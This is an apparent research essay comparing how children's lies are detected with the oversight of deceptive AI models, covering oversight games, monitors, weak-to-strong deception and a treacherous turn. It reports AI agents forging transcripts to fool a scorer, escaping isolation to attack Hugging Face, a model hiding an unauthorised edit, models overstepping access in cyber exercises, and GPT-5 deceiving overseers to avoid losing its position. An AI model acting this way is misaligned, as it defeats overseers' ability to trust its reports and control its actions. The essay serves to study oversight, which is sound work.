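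The clarity of the leak mattered a great deal. In one story, which the researchers left out of their main result because the suspect's reply was ambiguous, only about half of the adults found the suspect guilty. Wording had smaller effects, so a liar's choice of words can make a leak slightly harder to notice. The adults caught fewer lies when the suspect's first sentence was longer or contained a word such as "I". They caught 85% of the lies in the version with "I" but no mental-state word such as "think", compared with 90% to 91% in the other three versions.

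Children can detect leaks too. Yeter and colleagues later told 128 children aged 4 to 14 a story about a mother who finds a half-eaten apple in her bed. She asks her two sons who put something there. Peter says he did not put anything in her bed, and Tom says he did not put an apple there. The mother has never mentioned an apple. The experimenter tells the child, "You are the detective!", then asks who did it and why the child thinks so. The question avoids the word "lying" because young children do not fully understand it.

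In all, 111 children (87%) chose Tom, and 94 (73%) also explained that he had given himself away by mentioning the apple. The other 34 did not give that explanation; one reasoned that the apple and Tom's shirt were both green. These children seem to have been guessing, since exactly half of them chose Tom.

Older children were better at explaining the leak. One of the four five-year-olds could do it, as could 70% of the six-year-olds, 90% of the nine-year-olds and all the children aged 12 or over. The children were visitors to science festivals, so the age groups were uneven, and the study cannot establish exactly when the ability appears.

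To see the leak, a child has to set aside what they know and consider what Tom would know if he were innocent. The child has seen the apple in the pictures, but an innocent Tom has heard only that there was "something" in the bed. This is close to first-order belief understanding, which the researchers also tested, using a story about a character who doesn't know that someone has moved some chocolate. Of the children who could explain where he would look for it, 79% also explained Tom's leak, compared with 43% of the 21 who could not. The relation was still significant after the researchers controlled for age, but only just (p = 0.043).

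Second-order belief understanding did not separately predict who could explain the leak. This may be an important difference between liar and detector, because avoiding a leak takes second-order reasoning, while a listener only has to ask whether an innocent person could have known what the speaker said. If noticing a leak takes simpler reasoning than preventing one, a detector can be somewhat less able than a liar and still catch the lie. The evidence is tentative because the second-order task also required good verbal skills, which may have hidden a real relation, and because the researchers did not test the same children as liars.

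Both experiments probably overstate how well people notice leaks in ordinary life. The adults read short stories and the children heard one with pictures. The researchers had written each leak into a brief reply and asked people to play detective, whereas a leak in a real conversation may be one phrase in half an hour. The children also had to accuse one of two boys in the apple story, so their answers can't show how often they would accuse someone when nobody had leaked anything.

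### Young children facing adult liars

When young children judge what adults tell them, the capability gap favours the possible deceiver. Yeter and colleagues review earlier studies in which three-year-olds strongly tended to believe what they heard. By four, children can notice when a speaker contradicts himself, for example by describing a ball as both big and small. In a 2002 study by Kang Lee and others, children heard that a ghost had jumped out of a book and broken a glass. Most five- and six-year-olds called this a lie, while most younger children believed it.

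A child who believes everything judges every honest statement correctly but catches no lies, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Believing adults is still sensible for a three-year-old, who learns much about the world from what others say. Between four and six, children who have begun to doubt often call an honest mistake a lie, which raises their false-alarm rate.

These findings support the claim that a weak detector misses evidence a stronger one would use. They are less informative about the effect of the capability gap between detector and liar. The ghost story takes no adult skill to tell, and a three-year-old would presumably also believe it from a slightly older child. The younger children's own level of ability and their trust in what people told them held them back, regardless of how much more able the speaker was. A better test would have skilled and unskilled liars deceive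 the same children, but the studies in this review did not make that comparison.

### A two-step model

A detector that relies on leaks can catch a lie in two ways. The lie leaks and the detector notices, or the lie doesn't leak and the detector happens to flag it anyway. The hit rate is therefore

hit rate = L × R + (1 − L) × F

L is the chance that a lie leaks, R is the chance that the detector reads the leak and flags the lie, and F is the rate at which the detector flags statements without a leak. The adults in the crime-story experiment give R = 0.89 and F = 0.18. Suppose first that 74% of lies leak, which is close to the 76% of toddler liars who named the toy in the study by Evans and Lee:

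0.74 × 0.89 + 0.26 × 0.18 ≈ 0.71

If the liars become more skilled and only 10% of their lies leak, the same detector does much worse:

0.10 × 0.89 + 0.90 × 0.18 ≈ 0.25

If honest statements never leak, the false-alarm rate stays at 0.18 throughout, and balanced accuracy falls from about 0.76 to about 0.54 even though the detector is no less able than before.

The next table adds a weaker detector that reads only half of the leaks and one that reads all of them. F is 0.18 for all three detectors.

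| Chance that a lie leaks (L) | Hit rate, weaker detector (R = 0.50) | Hit rate, adults in the experiment (R = 0.89) | Hit rate, perfect reader (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Replacing the weaker detector with the perfect one raises the hit rate by 37 percentage points when most lies leak, by 5 points when one lie in ten leaks, and not at all when none do. A detector could catch more of the leak-free lies by flagging more statements as lies overall, but its false-alarm rate would rise just as much.

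All these inputs are illustrative. They combine results from toddlers who had peeked at a toy and adults reading crime fiction, and the weaker detector is invented. The value of F is especially weak because it comes from baseline statements that Yeter and colleagues wrote as truthful. The model assumes that people would flag leak-free lies as often as these statements, but the silent clips of Portuguese children and the experiments on detail suggest that such lies sometimes differ from the truth in other ways.

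Honest people can also appear to leak, like the toddlers who had not peeked but named the hidden bear anyway. If H is the chance of this happening, the false-alarm rate is H × R + (1 − H) × F, and the two rates together give

balanced accuracy = 0.5 + (L − H) × (R − F) / 2

L − H is how much more often liars leak than honest people do, and R − F is how much more often the detector flags statements with a leak than those without. The formula multiplies the two, so balanced accuracy is 0.5 whenever either is zero. Even an excellent detector therefore does no better than chance if liars leak no more often than honest people. The same is true of a detector that cannot tell which statements contain a leak, even if liars leak constantly.

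The model can also be used in reverse to estimate L, the share of lies that leak, from a measured hit rate. Bond and DePaulo's averages are a hit rate of 0.47 and a false-alarm rate of 0.39. If honest statements never leak and judges read 89% of leaks, then L is (0.47 − 0.39) / (0.89 − 0.39) = 0.16, or about one lie in six. This fits Levine's picture of a few transparent liars, but it fits equally well with everyone telling a transparent lie now and then.

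The deceiver mainly determines L and the detector mainly determines R, but each can influence the other's part. A detector can raise L by asking a question that is hard to answer without leaking, as the experimenters did when they asked children what the toy was. A deceiver can lower R by wording a leak so that it is harder to notice, or by lying about something the detector does not understand. Anyone who follows the apple story can work out that an innocent Tom would not have known about the apple, but a juror listening to an engineer's account of a bridge collapse may not know which details an innocent engineer could have known, and so could miss an obvious leak.

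## Tests with AI models of unequal ability

In tests with AI models, researchers can choose how capable the deceiver and the detector are, which they can't do with people. They can have a weak model judge a strong one, swap the roles, and repeat the test thousands of times. In most of these tests, the detector judges by reading a conversation, a program or a page of written reasoning.

### Four games between unequal players

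Engels and colleagues had up to 14 models play four games. Each model played both Houdini, the deceiver, and Guard, the overseer. Under their Elo formula, a Guard has a 36% chance of winning when rated 100 points below the Houdini, 24% at 200 points below, and 9% at 400 points below.

These percentages apply to ratings for the game itself. A Guard with 400 points less general ability than the Houdini has a 9% chance of winning only if two conditions hold. First, a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability must each win half the time. Second, each point of general ability must add one point to the game rating, for Guards and Houdinis alike. The second condition failed in all four games, because the slope, which is the number of game points that each general point adds, differed between Guards and Houdinis.

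In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to work out which player is the Mafia before that player eliminates too many of them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard, acting as judge, reads the debate and picks an answer. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini adds a hidden fault to a working program and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, a role-play, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from the company that built it and the Guard plays the system meant to stop it. A third model narrates and decides at the end whether the AI escaped.

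| Game | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating as general ability rises | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, more steeply than the Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays roughly flat | 9.4% |

The slopes differ because ability helps in different ways. In Debate, a more able model argues better for both the right answer and the wrong one, so the improvements cancel out. In Wargames, the Houdinis all used similar strategies, which may be why the more able ones did not win more.

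Engels and colleagues found that the slope in Backdoor Code was steep because more able models were better at writing faults that worked. A Houdini lost automatically if it failed five times to produce a working fault, and more able models failed less often. Working faults were no more likely to get past the Guard when a more able model had written them. In this test, then, general ability did not detectably improve concealment. That counts against the argument's first premise, though the faults were simple and often obvious to people.

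The success rates in the last column are not balanced accuracies, and the rate expected from chance differs between games. A judge in Debate who picks a side at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing, while players who act at random in the other games almost never win. In Backdoor Code, the win rates count only programs that the Houdini has tampered with, so a Guard that flagged every program would never lose.

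The estimates for a 400-point gap are also extrapolations. The general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, where the weakest model scored 1103 and the strongest 1377. The widest gap tested was therefore 274 points, and the estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond it.

### Dividing the gap into steps

The estimates also assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees one that is slightly more able. If this succeeds, the second model becomes trusted and oversees a third, and so on up to the model people are worried about. The gap at each step is smaller than the gap between the first model and the last, but every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for its steps.

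In this example, the total gap is 400 general points, and each general point adds one game point on both sides. The table applies the formula from Engels and colleagues to an even game and to one where the Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability.

| Number of steps | Chance of success, even game | Chance of success, Guard has a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
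| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

In the even game, dividing the gap into steps lowers the Guard's chance of success. With two steps of 200 points each, the Guard has a 24% chance of winning each step and about a 6% chance of winning both. When the game favours the Guard, two steps are better than one, but a third adds more risk than it removes. If the Guard's advantage is big enough, the best number of steps increases with the gap. For an overwhelming advantage, it approaches the gap multiplied by ln(10)/400, which is about nine steps for a gap of 1,500 points.

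Nested oversight therefore depends on finding a task that is much easier for the overseer than for the deceiver. It also depends on a failure at one step having no effect on the others, but a deceptive model that gets past its overseer becomes the overseer at the next step. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains by multiplying the chances of success at each step.

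### Larger monitors and stronger models

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested how much a detector gains from being larger. They trained models on maths problems with a loophole. In one version, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In the other, the marking program accepted any negative number. The models learned to exploit the loopholes, a behaviour called reward hacking, but their written reasoning often still looked like ordinary maths. With the second loophole, for example, a model could work through a problem as usual and then put a minus sign before its final answer.

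Monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters then read the responses of eight such models and judged whether each response was genuine. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and their count is a common measure of its size.) The researchers replaced the hint with a wrong answer, or graded the response with a correct program, and checked whether the model still succeeded, which let them label the cases without relying on a model's opinion.

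Larger monitors did better against every model, but the 72-billion-parameter monitor was not much better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Stronger models were harder to catch. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better written reasoning, which contained fewer mistakes for the monitor to notice.

Both results fit the two-step model of leaks, in which a better reader gains little once there is less to read. They are less informative about weak overseers, because the monitored models were much smaller than the largest monitor. The detector was usually the stronger party and still missed many cases. The models' reward came only from the marking program, not from misleading anyone, so the harmless-looking reasoning may have been a by-product.

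Other tests have given mixed results on whether stronger models are harder to catch. *FormalJudge* (2026) paired judges and agents of four sizes each. Plain model judges became less accurate as the agents grew, and the smaller judges did worse. But when Cooney and colleagues instructed 31 models to lie, a judge that read the written reasoning did better against the more capable ones.

### Errors where the overseer cannot see them

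Earlier research tested whether a strong model behaves worse on exactly those cases that its weak supervisor does not understand. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) called this behavior "weak-to-strong deception" in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They had a weak model label the less harmful reply in each of 4,000 pairs and trained a stronger model on those labels. They then repeated the training with a competing goal, such as a reward for harmful choices, and examined the new errors it caused.

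The deception score is the share of the new errors caused by the competing goal that occur in cases where the strong model knows the answer and the weak one does not. A model counts as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gives that answer at least 75% confidence. If the competing goal causes 100 new errors and 30 of them occur in such cases, the score is 0.30.

Yang and colleagues varied the ability of each model while holding the other fixed. The score rose as the strong model improved and fell as the weak one improved. In the first set of experiments, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the weak supervisor was the smallest version of GPT-2. Part of the increase is expected, because a more able model has more knowledge that its supervisor lacks. But in the case that Yang and colleagues examined most closely, the score grew faster than the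 supervisor's blind spot.

In a short version of nested oversight, the weak model supervised an intermediate model, which then supervised the strong one. This lowered the score, but much of the problem remained. Training only on labels that the weak model got right with high confidence did not help.

The name is misleading, however, because the strong model never tried to make the weak one believe anything. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) uses "deception" similarly, for confident errors by the strong model where the weak one is uncertain. The pattern could arise because the weak model's labels are least reliable where it is uncertain, so they do least there to counteract the competing reward. An overseer should worry about errors it can't see, whatever their cause, but these experiments are not evidence that a stronger model looks for its overseer's blind spots.

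### Skill at the task can matter more than general ability

In all this work, researchers rank models by general ability or size and assume that the ranking says something about skill at deceiving or detecting. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, measured the skills separately. They reduced Mafia to a conversation among three players: a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who knows nothing and has to decide which of them to believe. Ten models played all three roles over 14,000 games. If p is the mafioso's chance of winning, the results fit a simple formula:

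ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If v is zero, the villager votes at random and the mafioso wins half the time, regardless of skill. A higher v favors whichever of the two is more skilled, so it makes the villager a better detector only when the detective is ahead. If the detective is ahead by one point, raising v from 1 to 2 lowers the mafioso's chance of winning from 27% to 12%, but if the mafioso is ahead by one point, the same change raises it from 73% to 88%.

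Larger models had no consistent advantage. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, voted correctly in 85.7% of games, while Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time, did so in 50.6%, no better than chance. Detectives also did about 7 percentage points better when they spoke last. In the larger Mafia game of Engels and colleagues, by contrast, skill rose fairly steadily with general ability. The two studies used different models and rules, so a ranking of models from one version of the game may not hold in another.

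Debate experiments also suggest that the size of the general capability gap is a poor predictor. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer programming problems or visual puzzles and a weaker model judge whether the answers were right. They compared the judge's performance when it saw only the strong model's argument for its own answer with its performance when it also saw a critic's argument. The score in the last column is the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers.

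| Stronger model | Judge | Share of problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |

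The last pair has the smallest difference in solving ability, yet its judge gained about as much from the critic as the judges that were furthest behind. A critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once the critic had spoken. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. The models argued for answers they had chosen themselves, so the judges were mostly catching mistakes rather than lies.

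In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, with one copy assigned to argue for a false claim. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single advocate did not help. Debate made no significant difference for most of the eight weaker models that served as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

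The researchers ranked the people and the small open models as furthest behind the debaters in ability, yet the people improved and the models got worse. The comparison is not entirely fair, since about half of the people started with a false belief about the topic and so had more room to improve. Still, people learned from the debaters despite being far behind them.

A better procedure can also help a weak judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), adding a round of rebuttal nearly made up for weakening the judge, as measured by the accuracy of the model it helped train. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), the monitor was trained alongside the agent, and a smaller monitor eventually reduced deception about as much as the original one. When the monitor stayed fixed, deception fell at first and then rose sharply,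 because more elaborate stories and careful wording could still get past it.

### How much of the failure is the reader's

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, separates what a monitor misses from what nobody could detect in the same text. The best possible balanced accuracy is

0.5 + TV / 2

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the texts from honest and dishonest cases differ. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. The two-step model gives the same limit for a detector that flags every leak and nothing else. In that case, TV is the difference between how often liars and honest people leak.

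In Xu's experiment, an assistant tells a customer a personal detail that belongs either to that customer or, because of a fault, to someone else. The monitor reads the exchange and must decide which. When both details are equally plausible, TV is 0 and no monitor can beat chance. At the other extreme, the wrong detail is always the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. A 20-line program then gets every case right, but nine language models averaged 60.9%.

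More capable models were not clearly better, although nine models are too few to detect anything but a large effect. In a further comparison, telling the models to check whether the detail was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Without this instruction even the best model reached only about 70%, so a weak detector can do better than a strong one if only the weak one knows what to look for. The leaks were technical faults and not lies, but the result resembles what happened when human judges rated only how detailed a statement was.

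### What the comparisons leave mixed together

Most of the deceivers in these studies were following instructions. Engels and colleagues told the Houdinis what to attempt. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the models playing buyer and seller in a simulated car sale, but told the seller to hide a serious fault. Models differ greatly in how readily they deceive when they can choose whether to do so. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one player knows which room is deadly. Depending on the model, that player misled the others or didn't warn them in 6% to 100% of games. Telling every model to lie therefore fills the test partly with lies that some models would rarely tell otherwise. The studies of children had the opposite selection problem, because poor liars could confess and drop out of the sample.

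Size is a crude measure of a model's ability, especially across generations. Cooney and colleagues cite a ranking that places Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, below a newer reasoning model with 2 billion. Leaderboards are better but have their own bias. Chatbot Arena ratings come from people choosing the answer they prefer, so they may reflect an agreeable style as well as intelligence.

The labels can depend on ability too. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used a model to judge which responses were deceptive. The judge labeled 23.5% of 200 responses as deceptive under one set of instructions and 30.0% under a stricter set. Under both sets, the smallest models appeared deceptive about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. The stricter instructions counted attempts to make the reader believe something that the context did not support,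 and a confused small model could easily appear to be doing this. Very able deceivers create a different problem, because the judge labels any lie that fools it as honest, which makes the strongest deceivers look more honest than they are.

Even with perfect labels and ability scores, few of these studies could separate the size of the gap from the level of the two models. On the sloping part of the curves that Engels and colleagues fitted, the Houdini's lead in the game is

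E_H − E_G = c + (m_H × g_H) − (m_G × g_G)

where g_H and g_G are the general abilities of the two sides, m_H and m_G are their slopes, and c is a constant for the game. If the slopes are equal, only the difference between g_H and g_G matters. If they are unequal, the same gap gives different odds at different levels. Suppose that the Houdini's slope is 0, roughly as in Debate and Wargames, that the Guard's is 1, and that the Guard is 200 points behind in the game. Its chance of winning is 24%. If both models then gain 200 points of general ability, the gap between them is unchanged, but the Guard's chance rises to 50%.

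## Whether AI systems lie badly before they lie well

The argument's fourth premise, that AI deceivers are like children, is about how a deceiver gets from one level of ability to the next, while the results so far describe models at particular levels.

The same comparison can also be reassuring. Children lie badly before they lie well, so adults usually learn that a child lies while the lies are still easy to catch. If AI systems develop in the same order, clumsy deception will come first and overseers will have time to respond.

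### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a less comfortable possibility, which he called a treacherous turn, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak, and increasingly so as it gets smarter, then acts on its real aims without warning once it is strong enough to succeed. Its earlier cooperation is deceptive, but looks the same as that of an AI that shares its makers' aims.

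In the review article *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) accepts that nobody can rule out an AI hiding bad aims and later turning on its makers, but he sees no reason to think this especially likely. Goertzel, who works on building general AI, suggests studying AIs below human level to find out under what conditions they would do this. He expects that an AI with bad aims would blunder before it learned to hide them, and that people would notice, an outcome some writers call a "sordid stumble".

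Much of this disagreement is about timing. To deceive its makers about an aim, an AI has to have the aim, understand that they would object to it, and be able to hide it. If these develop with long gaps between them, the AI will first pursue its aim openly and then lie about it badly. If they develop almost together, there may be no clumsy stage to notice.

An AI may also have nothing to hide at first. Suppose it cares only about making people smile. While it is weak, the best method may be to make people happy, so it does that without pretence. Replacing people with something that smiles more reliably becomes practical only once the AI is far more capable. Tests for lying would have found nothing before then because the AI had told no lies. Goertzel's experiments on weaker AIs would probably miss this case too.

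### Clumsy deception in the Hugging Face break-in

The early-warning reply got an unplanned test in July 2026. OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of secret data, the flag. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

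Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. Before the attack, they worked together mostly on ways to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flag.

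Some of the agents learned to falsify their own transcripts. On the afternoon of 9 July, one shared a way to insert false text before a command's real output. Early on 11 July, another found a way to suppress the real output, and about six hours later a third could run one command while the transcript showed a different one. Some early attempts went badly. One agent's run ended about 22 seconds after its first successful forgery, probably because it had broken the system it was running on. METR found forgeries in at least 96 transcripts, and all of these forgeries were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST".

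The clumsy attempts came first, as the comparison with children predicts. But the agents went from the first widely shared technique to the most advanced one in about 40 hours, and each could publish its method for the others to copy. The transcripts preserved the early attempts, which are a useful warning only if someone reads them before the agents start using the better techniques.

An earlier warning had not been enough either. On 4 July, agents used OpenAI's internal software store so heavily that it stopped working. They were also exchanging messages through it. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, dealt with a weakness that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the store. It let the experiments restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were using the store to leave messages again. The early-warning reply therefore depends on people both noticing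 a blunder and drawing the right lesson from it.

The agents rarely seemed to be trying to fool people. The strongest examples METR found were bland labels on malicious material, such as a proposed code change titled "Draft: CI diagnostics". Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, argues in a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that the agents could easily have been sneakier if they had focused on human investigators instead of the scorer. If so, their clumsiness is weak evidence of how well they could have deceived people.

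### Incidents without a cover-up

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, examined four incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents.

This is mildly reassuring about Claude's tendency to hide things, but a model that treats its actions as part of an exercise has little reason to hide them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. Anthropic at first largely took such statements at face value, but later concluded that the reasoning was biased towards whatever let the model continue its task.

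To test this, Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the original evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

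This has no counterpart in the toy experiments, since a child who has peeked normally knows it. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* suggests one way that training could produce such reasoning, citing research in which models trained to exploit flaws in their tasks stopped representing this behaviour internally as deception. If something similar happened here, training could make a false account harder to catch without making the model a better liar, because the model would no longer be hiding anything it believed. The account can still mislead others. Anthropic tried a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the claim in the reasoning that the surroundings were simulated.

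Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which Mythos Preview, an earlier Claude model, gave itself permission to edit something it was not supposed to touch, then removed the traces and described this as innocent tidying. Researchers recognised the cover-up from the model's internal activity. Anthropic called such behaviour extremely rare. This example was already past the stage of lying badly, since the explanation was plausible on its face.

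### Why visible cases cannot reveal how many are hidden

The number of deceptive cases a search finds does not establish the total unless the share it caught is also known. METR's 96 transcripts with forgeries would mean about 107 in total if the search caught 90% of them, and 960 if it caught 10%. The search did miss some, including forgeries by PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the main message board.

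The lies that overseers catch are also likely to be clumsier than the ones they miss. Suppose agents tell 100 clumsy lies and 100 skilful ones, and an overseer catches 90 of the clumsy lies and 5 of the skilful ones. About 95% of the caught lies will be clumsy, although only half of all the lies were. A record made up mostly of clumsy lies is therefore poor evidence that AI systems lie badly.

METR partly answers this. It accepts that sufficiently good tampering might leave no trace in a transcript, but points out that the small tests it found are far from forgery that erases its own evidence. If agents had tried to progress from one to the other, some intermediate attempts should have been visible. This is a reasonable inference for the Hugging Face agents, whose techniques improved in stages. It would be much weaker for a model that was already skilful when the search began, because it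 assumes gradual development, which the possibility of a treacherous turn gives us reason to doubt.

A simpler problem is that a search can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, but it left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which staff came across while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is good evidence that the search could catch similar ones, but the initial scan might have missed a model that disguised its internet access.

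### How the comparison with children breaks down

An overseer may suddenly have to deal with a new model, whereas a parent deals with the same child from month to month. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected this to change substantially within months. Cotra makes a similar comparison over six months. At the start, typical cases involved single agents that altered a test or opened an answer file, while the July incident involved more than a thousand agents working together. Both comparisons concern what agents could do or attempt, so they are only indirect evidence of how convincingly models lie.

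Models' abilities are also more uneven than children's. Children learn to control their faces and their words at different ages, but a child's skills are still roughly typical for their age. The Hugging Face agents could break out of the software container meant to confine them, yet they planned their forgeries in written reasoning that a scorer with the full transcript could have read, much like a child naming the toy. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. This unevenness can help overseers, because a system with strong technical skills may still make a childish mistake, but such a mistake doesn't prove that the system is generally weak.

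Training can select for lies that nobody catches. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model tells 1,000 lies during training, half clumsy and half skilful, and the scorer catches 90% of the clumsy lies and 10% of the skilful ones. Of the 500 lies that earn a reward, 450 are skilful. Training then favours skilful lies even if the model does not understand what the scorer looks for. Punishment may have a similar effect on children, as Talwar suspects happened at the harsher school in West Africa, but a child tells far fewer lies and learns less from each one.

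This kind of selection is not inevitable. When Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found examples during training, but these did not become more common as training went on. Newer Claude models also showed less of it, perhaps because Anthropic had changed the training tasks. However, biased reasoning is different from lying, and we can infer little from this result about lies that Anthropic's tests would miss.

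Unlike children in psychology experiments, a model may have read a great deal about how people catch liars. The Hugging Face agents used what they had read about ExploitGym to plan against a check that did not exist. Such reading can mislead a deceiver, but overseers cannot rely on these mistakes, and publishing an accurate description of a check may help the next model avoid it.

Finally, adults remain more capable than a child for years, and one adult can watch the footage of a peeking child in minutes. METR's three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR did not notice the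 model lying to it, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

### The tendency to lie and the skill of lying

The hopeful analogy also depends on overseers seeing more lies, or at least no fewer, as a system becomes more dangerous. But how often a model lies is separate from how well it lies. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models a series of 14 connected consulting tasks for a fictional start-up. An AI supervisor judged the work and could ask for up to three attempts at each task, while unexpected events, such as missing data or a threat from investors, put the model under pressure. Afterwards an AI auditor read the whole history and marked deceptive steps.

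The share of steps marked as deceptive ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Models that deceived more also left the supervisor less satisfied with their work. One plausible explanation is that struggling models have more to cover up. DeepSeek V3.1, released five months after the March version, had a rate of 34%, so the tendency to deceive can change a lot between versions.

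The correlation has other possible explanations. The supervisor may have been less satisfied because it noticed the deception, and the auditor may have missed more of the better models' lies. Xu and colleagues mention "trickier" deception in leading models. Auditors who read the whole history found 7.1% more deceptive steps than auditors who judged only the step after each unexpected event, which suggests that some deception cannot be detected without context. The study did not separately measure how convincing each lie was, so it cannot show that skill at deception rose as the tendency to deceive fell.

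If stronger models lie less often but are harder to catch, undetected lies could increase even as detected lies fall. Suppose a weaker model lies in 60 of 100 tasks and its overseer catches 80% of the lies, detecting 48 and missing 12. A stronger model lies in only 20 of 100 tasks, but the overseer catches just 30% of those lies, detecting 6 and missing 14. Detected lies have fallen by almost nine-tenths, while undetected lies have increased. An overseer who took the drop in detected lies as a sign of honesty would overlook the increase in undetected lies, which matter most.

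The audience may also affect how often a model lies. In a small, informal experiment from July 2026, GPT-5 played an AI team leader that had made a costly mistake and might lose its position for admitting it. It deceived a human overseer in 56% of runs and an AI overseer in 94%. In a further test, an AI always reviewed the report, but the director who had told GPT-5 about the review was either a person or another AI. GPT-5 deceived the reviewer in 29 of 50 runs with a human director and in 45 of 50 with an AI director. With samples this small, the real difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 48 percentage points. The experiment also covered only one model and two similar scenarios, and another model labelled the transcripts, with only some human checking.

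If the pattern holds more widely, tests with human overseers will underestimate how often a model lies to AI monitors. With a human overseer, GPT-5 only left out its mistake or described the delivery as automatic, while about half of its deceptive reports to an AI overseer also went further, for example by inventing a review. An overseer with access to the firm's records could discover that the review never took place, but an omission gives the overseer no such claim to check.

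## Questioning a liar without outside facts

An overseer without the firm's records could not have checked whether the review GPT-5 invented had taken place, but could have asked GPT-5 who carried it out, when, and what they found. Answers to such questions are the easiest evidence for a weaker overseer to get, because collecting them takes only a conversation. The argument's fifth premise implies that a strong enough deceiver can answer all of them without giving itself away.

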